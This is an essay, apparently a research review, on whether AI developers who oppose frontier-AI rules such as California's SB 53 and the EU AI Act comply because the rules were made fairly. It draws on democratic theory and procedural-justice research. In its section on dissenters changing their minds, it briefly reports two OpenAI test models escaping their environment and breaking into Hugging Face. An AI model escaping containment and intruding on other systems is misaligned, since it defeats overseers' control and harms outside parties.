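# When do stakeholders accept AI rules they disagree with because of how the rules were made?

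## What it means to accept a rule one disagrees with

People and organisations often follow rules they think mistaken. Political philosophers, social psychologists and students of regulation have long asked why, and one answer is that they may follow a rule because it was made fairly. The question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written a growing body of rules for the most capable models since 2023. Some of the companies and researchers subject to those rules, here called dissenters, argued against them beforehand and still think them wrong. If fair rule-making can lead dissenters to go along with the rules, regulators can rely less on inspections and fines. Otherwise, regulators need another reason to spend months on consultation.

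### Agreement, acceptance and compliance

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), each large frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company tests its models for catastrophic risks, what it does when it finds one, and how it protects its models from theft. The statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. A developer's managers might think the framework is useless because they believe that such disasters are very unlikely, or that a published document will do nothing to prevent one.

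Accepting a rule takes more than complying with it but less than agreeing with it. Under SB 53, for example, a company complies if it publishes its framework and follows it for any reason, including fear of a fine. Its managers agree if they come to think the framework worthwhile. The company accepts the law if it still thinks the law is wrong but treats it as binding, and does not try to evade it or to undo it outside the agreed channels. It can still tell the legislature that the law is a waste of effort, back a repeal bill or challenge the law in court. But it would not evade the law by, for instance, writing a framework so vague that no conduct could breach it, which is a real temptation because each company writes its own framework and is penalized for breaking it.

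A developer with a deliberately empty framework might comply, at least on paper, without accepting the law. A company may also regard the law as fully binding and still miss the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident because it staffed its legal team badly.

Academic work usually discusses these matters under the term "legitimacy," which has two senses. A rule-maker is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make the rule, and in the sociological sense if those bound by the rule believe it has that right. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) uses the sociological sense and divides it into "value-based" legitimacy, a felt obligation to obey, and the "behavioral" legitimacy this leads to, which is actual compliance.

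The link between attitudes and behaviour is less secure than it sounds. *Research on police legitimacy*, a review, found only weak evidence for it. *From Judgment to Action* (2026) raises a similar problem in management research, where researchers have mostly assumed that people support whatever they judge to be proper. A chief executive's statement that a consultation was fair is therefore some evidence of the company's attitude, but little evidence of what the company will do.

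### Kinds of AI rule and whom they bind

A statute binds everyone who fits its definitions, whether or not they consented. California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety framework only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including its affiliates' revenue. New York and Illinois have passed comparable laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as statutes on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

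It is not always obvious which companies cross a computing threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine sets of frontier-AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, used public estimates from May 2026 and found three models, from two companies, trained with more than 10^26 operations. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26, enough to trigger the heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act. One model above California's threshold is enough to bring a large company under the state's rule, but a company the rule does not cover cannot be counted as complying reluctantly.

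An official code of practice is less binding than the statute it relies on. The European code for general-purpose AI gives companies one way to show that they meet the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is optional, but a company that declines must meet its duties under the Act by other means. A company can also sign only part of the code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole code and adds that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A second European code, on labelling AI-generated content, had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

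Technical standards are specifications published by a standards body, for instance on how to run a risk assessment. A standard has no binding force until a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a law, and that reference can be loose. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards, which leaves the company considerable discretion.

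Voluntary commitments, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments that twenty AI companies signed in May 2024, bind those who make them, but courts do not enforce them. Professional norms are even looser. They are what researchers expect of one another, such as leaving out of a paper details that would help someone build a weapon. Reviewers, employers and colleagues uphold these norms by approving or disapproving of what researchers do.

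The kind of rule affects where researchers can find dissenters. A statute applies to everyone in its scope, including people who oppose it. The strongest opponents of a voluntary code or pledge can decline to sign, so compliance among signatories may reflect who chose to sign and be poor evidence of how the rule-making process affected anyone's willingness to comply.

### The test, and what else might explain compliance

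Dissenters comply with rules all the time, mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with procedure. A case counts as acceptance owed to a fair procedure only if it passes a three-part test:

1. The party still thinks the rule wrong.
2. It complies, or at least refrains from evasion.
3. It would not have done so had lawmakers made the same rule unfairly.

Comparing a law with a version made unfairly is difficult because California cannot pass SB 53 twice, once with hearings and once without. Experimenters can set up that comparison with volunteers, but for actual laws one has to rule out other explanations for acceptance. The comparison also excludes companies that obey any valid law as a matter of policy. Their compliance can look like respect for fair procedure, but they would have obeyed the unfair version too.

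The obvious explanation to rule out is that companies comply because they fear penalties. California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a single fine would do little to deter it, though fines for repeated violations might. In July 2025 the European Commission announced that enforcement for new models would start a year after the rules took effect, so companies that complied during that year did so before they could be fined, but with future fines in mind.

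Market access can also lead companies to follow rules they disagree with. A company that wants European customers has to meet the AI Act whatever it thinks of how the Act was drafted. The European Commission promised companies that signed the code a simpler way to comply, more predictability and less paperwork. A firm could sign for those benefits even if it disliked the code and distrusted the people who wrote it.

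The effect of reputation is harder to measure. CSIS describes a public tracker that grades companies on the Seoul commitments. Anthropic received a B minus and the other leading companies a C or worse. Such grades give a company a reason to keep a promise it regrets making, but the low scores suggest that this reason is often not enough.

A dissenter may also have changed its mind. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The month before, two models that OpenAI was testing internally had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and none of the law's disclosure rules covered the event. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Its policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also cites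 SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as evidence of a consensus that Congress should build on. A party that now finds a law too weak is no longer a dissenter in the relevant sense, so its conduct doesn't show how losers respond to defeat. The most likely cause of OpenAI's shift is the break-in, which had nothing to do with how California made the law.

Finally, the rule may require no change in behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states mostly choose treaties that require little change. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the treaties were undemanding, and not that enforcement matters little, as some scholars had concluded. They give the example of a school board member who compares concerts in her own district, where rehearsal time was cut, with concerts in a district without cuts.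 She hears few wrong notes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that orchestras with less practice choose easier pieces. Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

SB 53 does not look deep by that measure. Its findings state that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the bill "light-touch" and narrower than its predecessor, which the governor had vetoed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk practices and the state checks their claims. CSIS found that across the American states, demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.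 Compliance would be more telling from a company that had no framework before the law, or from one that would have dropped its framework once a competitor did.

### A simple model

These considerations fit into a small piece of arithmetic. Let C be the cost of complying, over and above what the party would have spent anyway. Let S be the loss it expects from not complying: the likely fine, the lost sales, the damage to its name. Let V be the weight the party gives the rule because of how the rule-makers went about it, in the same units as the other two, with V at zero if they went about it unfairly. The party complies when C is no more than S + V. Had the process been unfair, it would have complied only when C was no more than S. Procedure therefore decides the matter when

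S < C ≤ S + V.

If complying costs a developer 10 (C) and the expected consequences of refusing amount to 6 (S), whether it complies can depend on how much it values a fair process. If a fair process is worth 3 to the developer, the total in favor of complying is 9, so it refuses. The process made it more willing to comply, but not enough to change its decision. If the process is worth 5, the total is 11 and the developer complies, which it would not have done for fear of the consequences alone. If S is 12, the developer complies whatever it thinks of the process. The same is true when the rule costs nothing to follow, because C is then zero.

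The split between S and V follows an old division in the study of regulation. Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, call the two sides the logic of consequences and the logic of appropriateness, and think regulators do best by combining them. Experimenters can also vary the two sides separately. The three experiments in *The Behavioral Implications of Individual Legitimacy Judgments* changed the normative side by rewording the choices and the instrumental side by changing what participants stood to gain.

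Outside a laboratory, these quantities are less independent. Tyler and Mentovich's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023), a guide to research on why people obey public-health law, reviews evidence that threats can weaken people's own commitment to rules. Suppose a regulator raises the fine, increasing S from 6 to 8, but the developer resents the threat and V falls from 5 to 1. The total drops from 11 to 9, and the developer stops complying. Setting V at zero for an unfair process is also a simplification, because such a process may provoke defiance and make V negative. If V were minus 3, even a developer with S at 12 would refuse a rule that cost it 10, because the total would be only 9.

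Demanding rules need more from S or V, and a worked example by Downs and colleagues gives some idea of how much more. Two states with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each punishes cheating by raising its tariffs again. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Permanent punishment sustains a cut of at most about 37 per cent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefit of the deal. For fair procedure to sustain a demanding AI rule, V would have to fill a similar gap. Downs and colleagues saw very little evidence that anything but better enforcement could do so for treaties.

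### Making a rule and enforcing it

V refers to fairness in making a rule and leaves open what fairness consists of. Much of the research instead concerns fairness in applying an existing rule. Tyler and Mentovich use the example of a smoking ban to distinguish polite, even-handed enforcement by inspectors from letting smokers and bar owners join the discussion of whether to have a ban and what it should contain.

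Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law*, the study behind much of this literature, is about how rules are enforced rather than how they are made. Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked about their experience of police and courts, such as how fair the procedures were when an officer stopped them. A driver who is stopped can judge the officer's conduct but had no hand in writing the traffic code. The survey did not measure the effect of helping to write the rules.

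The Chicago survey also shows how hard it is to measure compliance by asking people. In the first round, Tyler asked whether respondents had ever taken inexpensive goods from a shop without paying, and all 1,575 answered "never". The second round offered finer gradations near the bottom of the scale, so that people could admit to rare offences. Companies have at least as much reason as shoplifters to deny breaking rules.

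Frontier developers often deal with different people when rules are made and when they are enforced. In California, legislators held the hearings and passed SB 53, and the Attorney General brings the cases. In Europe, independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission's AI Office monitors those who signed it. A developer might think the rule-making was fair but the enforcement arbitrary, or the reverse, so evidence about one kind of fairness is only indirect evidence about the other. The political scientist Margaret Levi counts both among the marks of a trustworthy government, but Levi (2019) adds that trustworthiness does not always explain whether people regard a government as legitimate. They also need a justification for its actions that they accept as good. A developer that has heard no such justification for publishing a safety framework may still think publishing one is useless,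 even after a very fair hearing, and give the hearing little weight.

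## Why a fair procedure might give a dissenter a reason to comply

Some developers may give the fairness of California's hearings a lot of weight and others none. Political philosophers ask how much weight developers ought to give it, which is a question of normative legitimacy. Much of this work comes from writers on democracy who assume that disagreement is permanent and ask what reasons to comply the winners of a vote can honestly give the losers.

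### The argument from fair disagreement

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what the rule should be, and further discussion will not settle the matter.
2. They need a common rule all the same.
3. A procedure that gives each of them an equal say treats each person's judgement with respect.
4. Those who lose therefore have a reason to comply, and this reason does not depend on the rule being right.

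The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is one of the main defenders of this view. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he imagines a citizen who has lost a vote and asks why she should "accept, comply, or put up with" the result. Telling her that the law is good will not help, because she has heard the case for it and disagrees. Her opponents can only explain how the legislature reached its decision. She may then ask why those few hundred people got to decide, and why they did not give more weight to the members who thought as she does. Waldron replies that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the legislators, and that majority rule gives each opinion the greatest weight possible while weighting all opinions equally. He requires only reasonable fairness, so a few badly drawn districts do not defeat the reply. But it fails if another available procedure would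 have been fairer and might have produced the opposite result.

A dissenter who is satisfied with this thinks SB 53 is a bad law but that companies ought to follow it. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called this kind of position a paradox of democracy. Waldron thinks the paradox arises in any political theory that covers both what to do and how to make decisions when people disagree.

*Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014) defends the view that breaking a democratic law is disrespectful because everyone had an equal say in it, so "by disobeying it you fail to respect our equality". Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, has written that a person who ignores a democratic law treats himself "like a god or the others like children". Jason Brennan quotes and disputes that line in *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), an extract from his book *Against Democracy*.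 This accusation of arrogance looks weak against a frontier developer, whose engineers know more about its models than legislators do. A better complaint is that the developer acts on its own judgement in a matter that affects everyone, while everyone else has to accept being outvoted.

Waldron, whom Eisgruber quotes in *Democracy and Disagreement*, objects to judging whether a law respects people by whether it protects them properly, because people also disagree about which results are respectful. A safety campaigner may think that only a cap on dangerous training runs respects the people at risk, while a developer may think that a cap violates its freedom to do research. Using either view to test whether a law is respectful would decide the dispute in advance.

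### Reasons that do not depend on content

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called reasons of this kind "content-independent". Their force does not depend on the merits of the action they require, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003). If California had given developers 10 or 20 days to report a safety incident instead of 15, they would have had the same reason to meet the deadline.

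Joseph Raz, who developed the idea furthest, thought that a binding rule not only adds weight to one side but also gives people a reason to disregard certain other considerations, typically convenience and ordinary preference. In the last section's arithmetic, fair procedure was a weight, V, that a developer added to its fear of the consequences. On Raz's view, it would reduce the burden that the developer counts against complying. If that burden is 10, and 7 of it is nuisance, a developer that treated the rule as binding would ignore the 7 and weigh only the remaining 3. It also would not treat a fine as the price of breaking the rule. An English court held in 1984 that nobody can obtain the right to disobey the law by paying a penalty.

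Several philosophers doubt that it is ever reasonable to ignore a valid consideration completely. Some prefer to say that a rule creates a presumption, which good enough evidence can rebut. Flanigan, in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, argues that laws give people reasons to obey that don't depend on what the laws require, but that these reasons only sometimes amount to an obligation. A fair vote on SB 53 could therefore count in favour of complying without being decisive.

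### Does AI safety need a common rule?

Frontier developers could follow different rules on many points. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a model for dangerous abilities, and if every company had to use the same test, nobody would find out whether another worked better. SB 53 leaves this choice to the companies. The premise that people need a common rule is therefore rather weak for rules about testing methods.

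The reason to comply is stronger where one company's mistake would harm people who had no part in it. Christiano defines a "common world" as one in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are bound up with nearly everyone else's, and he thinks equal votes are especially suitable there. If a model helped someone cause a deadly epidemic, its developer would very quickly be in a common world with its neighbours and competitors. Leaving each company to decide for itself is also a policy, and people who fear the danger would have to live under it. So a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary and no rule is needed still has to settle with them whether to have one.

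In Christiano's *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), however, a fair vote has authority only within limits set by rights such as freedom of expression and association. A law that forbade researchers to publish criticism of AI policy would fall outside those limits, so the vote would not oblige its opponents to comply. A norm against publishing instructions for a weapon is a harder case because it restricts expression to protect other people's lives.

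The argument also assumes there is a community able to decide. Latham-Gambi, in *The Circumstances of Politics*, warns that too much attention to disagreement can hide how fragile a shared political life is. American and Chinese developers may greatly need a common rule, but they have no common legislature, and the need alone doesn't create one.

### Who is owed a say

For Waldron, a citizen has a claim to an equal vote because she is one of the many people the law binds. A frontier developer's claim to take part seems more like that of Supreme Court justices, who settle cases by majority vote but represent nobody. Waldron calls the justices' claim "functional, not a matter of entitlement". Legislators should likewise hear the developer because it knows things they need to know. If they refuse, they will probably write a worse law, but they do not wrong the company as they would wrong a citizen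 by taking away her vote.

The people who work for the company or own it have that claim, but those who are citizens already vote, so giving the company a vote as well would count them twice. Voice, meaning the chance to put a view to the deciders beforehand, causes less trouble because one person can speak without silencing another, though in practice a large company will get far more of it than a worried parent. Christiano's emphasis on equal stakes is a reason not to give companies a right to extra influence, since the developer mostly stands to lose money while other people could lose their lives.

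Christiano thinks a democracy's authority fails for a "persistent minority", a sizeable group that never or almost never gets its way. American developers hardly fit that description, since the demanding state bills failed and those that passed mostly mirrored industry practice. Researchers who want much stricter rules have a better claim to have kept losing, but losing repeatedly on one issue is different from belonging to a group that loses on nearly all of them.

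The argument applies poorly to people abroad. A farmer in Kenya could die in a catastrophe caused by a model trained in California, but had no vote on SB 53. The law does not require the farmer to do anything, so there is no compliance to justify. The farmer can still dispute the Californians' claim to have treated everyone affected as an equal. Christiano thinks outsiders should have some say, for now through negotiation between states, provided that their governments really represent them and the stronger side does not take unfair advantage. Few governments have had much part in negotiations over frontier AI, so most people do not yet have this kind of say.

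The AI Act binds an American developer that sells in Europe, but the developer's American staff cannot vote in European elections. Christiano wrote in 2011 that the European Union was "clearly not democratic yet", so even its own citizens might question the vote. He does think that outsiders have a duty to respect what a reasonably democratic society decides for itself, which gives the developer some reason to comply. Its choice to do business in Europe seems to me a stronger reason, but one that has little to do with having an equal say.

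The argument is weaker still for rules that AI companies write themselves. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense and distinguishes it from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals safely. Its example is social media companies, which set up appeals and, in Meta's case, a court-like Oversight Board. These procedures could make moderation less arbitrary, but they could not justify a private company making rules for public speech. Similarly, a developer that consults widely before deciding what its models may say has given users who dislike the result a hearing, but has not told them why it gets to decide.

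### Must the procedure also tend to get things right?

In *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, David Estlund (2000) concludes that fairness cannot be what gives laws their authority. He writes that fairness alone gives "very weak reasons to comply" to people who think the procedure got the answer wrong. A coin toss, for example, is perfectly fair because both sides have an equal chance of winning, but nobody would let one decide whether companies must report safety incidents.

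Waldron had seen this coming. He replied that majority rule gives each person a better chance of deciding the result than a lottery that picks one person's view at random. Estlund checked the mathematics. Take an odd number of voters, n, and suppose that each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. Then one voter decides the result only if the other m = n − 1 votes are tied, which happens with probability

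C(m, m/2) / 2^m,

where C(m, m/2) is the number of ways to split the others into equal halves. In the lottery, each person's chance is 1/n. With 101 voters, the chances are about 8 per cent under majority rule and 1 per cent in the lottery, so Waldron was right about the numbers. But Estlund doesn't see why a fair-minded person should care about having the largest equal chance of being decisive. If that were the aim, legislatures should be tiny, because with only three voters the chance rises to 50 per cent.

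In Estlund's view, majority rule differs from a coin flip because large and varied groups of people argue over the evidence before they vote, which improves the odds of a sensible decision. Under his position, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, a law binds because it came from a procedure that is fair and has some tendency to get things right, and it can bind even when the procedure reaches a wrong decision. The two sides need not first agree on the right answer. Scientists trust a good experimental method without already knowing the result, and a developer and its critics could likewise agree that a legislature does better when it hears evidence and revisits its mistakes, even if one side puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and the other at 30 per cent.

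Estlund resists having experts write the rules, though his view may seem to support it, because reasonable people can dispute any proposed group's claim to know best. This objection applies to the thirteen experts who wrote the European code and to the companies' own safety teams.

Estlund also finds a more basic problem in Waldron's position. Waldron seems to hold that power is legitimate only if nobody has a reasonable objection to its basis, and also that reasonable people disagree about everything, including fairness. Together, these views imply that no government is legitimate. Estlund would avoid this conclusion by counting some objections as unreasonable even though they are neither mad nor malicious. Suppose a developer sincerely believes that people who have never trained a model should not regulate those who do. To hold that the rules still bind the developer, Estlund must say that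 this objection is unreasonable as well as mistaken, and I doubt the developer would accept that.

Raz's test of authority, which *The Problem of Authority* calls the "service conception", is whether people are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to them if they follow the authority than if they rely on their own judgement. For AI rules, the answer depends on the company and the question. A start-up with no safety staff would probably do better to follow a published rule on testing. A leading developer might do worse, because its own staff know more about testing than the people who wrote the rule. But its judgement is also suspect when it decides whether to release a profitable model that has done badly in its tests, because it has so much money at stake. So it might owe the same law deference on release decisions but very little on test design.

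Raz's test judges an authority one question at a time, which is a useful corrective to talk of obeying "the law" as a whole, but it leaves out whether the decision procedure is fair. Andrei Marmor argues in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that a public authority also needs a fair procedure, and Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test does not capture when a democracy is legitimate. If a foreign government imposed an excellent panel of safety experts on California, the panel might pass Raz's test on every question, and Californians would still have a grievance.

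Estlund's account seems to fit AI rules best. If a legislature held fair votes but refused to look at new evidence about the models, it would treat all sides equally, but dissenters would have less and less reason to comply with its rules.

### When the dissenter expects a catastrophe

Thinking SB 53 is far too weak doesn't give a developer a reason to break it, even if the developer expects the next generation of models to kill millions. The law sets a minimum, and nothing in it prevents the developer from doing more.

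The difficult case is a developer that expects a demanding rule to slow it down and hand the lead to a reckless rival, and so believes that complying would make a catastrophe more likely. Ten's *The Limits of Democratic Authority* sets out Christiano's distinction between considerations that undercut a democratic decision and those that merely count against it. A law that strips someone of the vote undercuts its own authority, so there is no duty to obey it. A foolish AI law treats nobody as an inferior, so there is still a reason to comply with it, though something weightier may override that reason, as millions of deaths surely could. People who lose an ordinary vote can also try again next year, which makes losing easier to bear, but a later vote can't undo a catastrophe.

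But this excuse holds only if the rival is more reckless, the rule causes enough delay to matter, and the developer's own lead would prevent the disaster. The developer also has a financial interest in believing all this. Raz observed that people are liable to bias in their own interest, and that we may therefore prefer decision-makers whom the decision does not affect. He was writing about legislators, but the point applies at least as well to a company judging its competitors. Several developers could each conclude that the others were the reckless ones, and if they all broke the rule, it would protect nobody. If the reason to comply is a presumption that good evidence can rebut, a private suspicion about a rival is not good enough evidence. And the excuse fails for a rule like SB 53, because publishing a framework is unlikely to make any developer lose its lead.

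A company has much less reason to defer to a fair vote when the rule targets that company alone. Waldron concedes, crediting Ronald Dworkin with persuading him, that the people in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on which of them goes overboard, though they may vote on a general rule for choosing. By the same reasoning, a fair majority could set safety conditions for all frontier developers, but its vote to close one named company would give that company much less reason to comply.

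### What a dissenter may do

All these accounts allow a dissenter to comply with a rule while still arguing against it. Even when Raz describes reasons to set some considerations aside, those reasons only restrict which considerations people act on.

These writers disagree more about litigation. Waldron thinks judges have a weaker claim than elected legislators to settle disputes about rights, so in his view a developer that asks a court to strike down a law for violating rights is appealing from the fairer procedure to the less fair one. Christiano would allow such challenges if courts reliably stop violations of basic rights and leave other laws alone, though he was not sure that American courts do. Abiri thinks impartial review is one of the things that lead people to recognise a rule as rightful. Waldron's objection applies less to suits over which government may regulate frontier AI,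 because the question there is which legislature's vote should count.

A developer might go further and refuse openly, announcing that it will not publish a framework, giving its reasons and waiting for the Attorney General to act. This is more respectful than evasion, though it is neither compliance nor acceptance. The public knows what the company is doing and can answer it, tighten the law or decide that the company has a point. A company that publishes an empty framework denies the public that chance while appearing to comply. Christiano notes that willingness to submit to punishment is often taken as a sign of good faith. For a company with billions in revenue, accepting a $1 million fine is very weak evidence of good faith. An offer to stop selling the model until a court had ruled would be more convincing.

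Estlund adds that the state can have a right to punish someone who had no duty to obey. A driver may do nothing wrong by passing a stop sign on an empty road, and the state may still be right to fine him. Similarly, a developer might be right to report an incident three days late because its engineers were busy containing it, and California might still be right to fine it. Under Raz's test, a dissenter may owe the rule no deference on a point where it actually knows better, but feeling sure that it does is not enough.

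A company can also leave, for example by keeping its models off the European market, and a researcher who objects to an employer's rules can resign. Leaving is honest, and nobody can then complain that the dissenter enjoys the benefits of a market while ignoring its rules. But if a company moves its training to a country without such rules, the danger may be no smaller. Its models could still kill the people it left behind, who now have even less say over what it does.

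## What makes a procedure fair in the eyes of those it binds

A fair vote may give the losers a reason to comply even if they think it was unfair, but their behavior depends on what they think. A developer that believes California's legislators had settled the text of SB 53 before the hearings began will give those hearings no weight, even if it is wrong. Psychologists have studied procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision is made, since the 1970s. Most of their evidence comes from courts, police encounters and workplaces, so applying it to AI rules takes some guesswork.

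### Control over the evidence and control over the result

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, began this research by distinguishing process control, the ability to choose what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, from decision control, the ability to determine the result. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, uses the distinction to sort the usual ways of settling a dispute. Parties who bargain keep both kinds of control. In mediation they give up some control over the process but can still refuse the settlement. In an American trial they present their own cases and a judge or jury decides. They have neither kind of control when an inquisitor both gathers the evidence and rules on it.

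A committee hearing on an AI bill is something like a trial, except that the legislators choose the witnesses, so a developer has limited process control and no decision control. A company controls whether it signs a voluntary code, but not what the code requires.

Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and evaluate several ways of resolving them. The descriptions left out words such as "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority thought the fairest was the adversarial procedure, in which an advocate argues for each side and a third party decides. Other researchers later got the same result in European countries with inquisitorial courts, so familiarity with adversarial courts can't be the whole explanation. But people with strong bargaining power often prefer to keep control of the decision, according to MacCoun. A leading AI company may well prefer negotiation to a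 hearing.

Process control can skew the evidence. In another of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, advocates gave the decision-maker a more lopsided selection of the facts than a neutral investigator did. The researchers came to think that adversarial procedures suited conflicts between parties' interests and inquisitorial ones suited disputes about the truth. AI rules involve both. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is a question of fact, while disagreement over how much developers should spend to prevent it is largely a conflict between interests.

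Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, tested this division in three experiments with members of the public. Participants saw a whodunit murder case as mainly about truth, and cases that required comparing someone's conduct with a reasonable person's as mainly about justice. They were also more willing to accept a tribunal and its decision when the procedure suited the dispute. A developer might similarly accept a neutral laboratory's findings about the pathogen and still expect to argue its own case about the costs.

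MacCoun doubts that anyone can keep the two kinds of dispute apart in practice. Critics raised the same doubt in the 1970s, when American officials considered a "science court" of experts to rule on the facts behind public policy. At a 1976 hearing in Virginia, they questioned whether such a court could separate the facts from the moral and political questions, and the idea faded.

### Leventhal's six criteria

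In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a longer list of what people look for in a procedure. The table below gives hypothetical examples of AI rule-makers meeting and breaking each of his six criteria.

| Criterion | Meaning | Met | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment of different people and over time | An agency gives every large developer 15 days to report an incident | It quietly lets one company take a month |
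| Freedom from bias | No favouritism or outside interest | A panel replaces a drafter who owns shares in a developer | A developer's paid adviser writes the exemption it needs |
| Accuracy | Decisions of objectively good quality | Drafters try out a proposed safety test and drop it when it misses known dangers | They copy a computing threshold from a news story that got it wrong by a factor of ten |
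| Correctability | Ways to reverse unfair or mistaken decisions | A developer can appeal if the agency classes its model as high-risk | Nobody can correct a misprinted threshold until the legislature meets again |
| Representation | A part in the decision for those it affects | Start-ups, academics and safety groups comment on the draft alongside the largest companies | The agency shows the draft only to the three largest companies |
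| Ethicality | Conduct that meets general standards of fairness and morality | Officials protect the trade secrets that companies show them | Officials invite comments on a text they have privately agreed not to change |

Tyler points out in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) that, of Leventhal's criteria, only representation also appears in Thibaut and Walker's theory. Leventhal left it unclear whether he meant control over the process, the decision or both. The same ambiguity can arise in AI rulemaking, where a company promised "representation" may expect the draft to change when the agency meant only that it would listen.

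The criteria can also conflict. Judges can fit a sentence to the individual offender only if they are free to give different sentences for the same crime. A regulator that designs separate tests for each model may learn more about the dangers, but it will find it harder to convince developers that it treats them alike.

### What people in Chicago cared about

Tyler used the first round of his Chicago survey to find out how much each criterion matters to people's judgments of fairness. Of the people he interviewed, 652 had substantial dealings with the police or courts in the past year. Nearly half of these had called the police for help, 31 per cent had been stopped by the police, and 23 per cent had gone to court. He asked them, among other things, how much chance they had to state their case, whether officials had lied to them, and whether they knew of any agency that would take a complaint.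 He then compared their answers with their ratings of how fair the procedures and their treatment had been.

The best predictor of how fair people judged the procedure to be was how hard they thought the officials had tried to be fair, which had a standardised weight of 0.30. If two people answered everything else the same way, the one who rated the officials' effort a standard deviation higher would on average judge the procedure 0.30 standard deviations fairer. Honesty had a weight of 0.23, and ethicality, which Tyler measured by politeness and concern for people's rights, had 0.21. Representation and the quality of decisions had 0.17 each, correctability 0.14 and bias 0.07. Consistency made no significant difference.

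Together, these criteria accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in how fair people thought the procedure was. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because asking whether officials tried to be fair comes close to asking whether they were fair.

Representation counted more than twice as heavily in disputes as in other dealings, so its weight for a contested AI rule is probably higher than the overall figure. People who had done badly also gave more weight than others to how hard the officials had tried to be fair. Tyler concluded that they were looking for the motives behind the officials' conduct. A developer that loses a fight over a bill may likewise care less about the hours of hearings than about whether the committee's chair wanted to hear its evidence.

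The result for consistency is surprising because four earlier studies had found it to be the most important criterion. Tyler's explanation is that few of his respondents were in a dispute with another party. They may also have had little idea how the police treated other people. AI companies, by contrast, watch each other closely and would soon notice if a regulator gave a rival more time. MacCoun describes a later study of firms, Makkai and Braithwaite's work on nursing home executives, as giving only mixed support for the importance of procedure in general.

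Across the two rounds of interviews, people's early opinion of the police and courts predicted their later compliance better than their early compliance predicted their later opinion. MacCoun takes this as support for the view that perceived fairness affects compliance, though he warns that unreliable measurement can mislead this kind of analysis. That is a real concern here, because everyone in the survey at first denied ever having shoplifted. Tyler's own summary, *Obeying the Law in America*, ranks people's moral views as the strongest influence on everyday compliance and the legitimacy of the authorities as the second. Both had an effect separate from the risk of getting caught.

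More recently, Tyler and Mentovich have reduced the list to four items: voice, neutrality, trust and respect. Accuracy and a way to appeal are no longer separate items, though a company facing large fines would probably rank both near the top.

### Why people want a say

Thibaut and Walker thought that people want a say because it improves their chances of a favorable outcome. For example, a developer that can show legislators its test results is more likely to get a threshold it can accept. On this instrumental account, a hearing has value only if it might change the result or the speaker believes it might. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, defend a version in which having a say makes people think they will get what they want.

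In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending motor-accident claims of up to $15,000 to short, informal arbitration hearings. MacCoun helped to evaluate the scheme. Few such claims had reached trial before, because the parties had settled 92 per cent of them privately. Under the scheme, private settlements fell to 45 per cent as people took the hearing instead, and cases took longer to finish. When researchers asked litigants why, their most common answer was that they wanted to tell their side of the story, which they rated as more important than winning or keeping their costs down.

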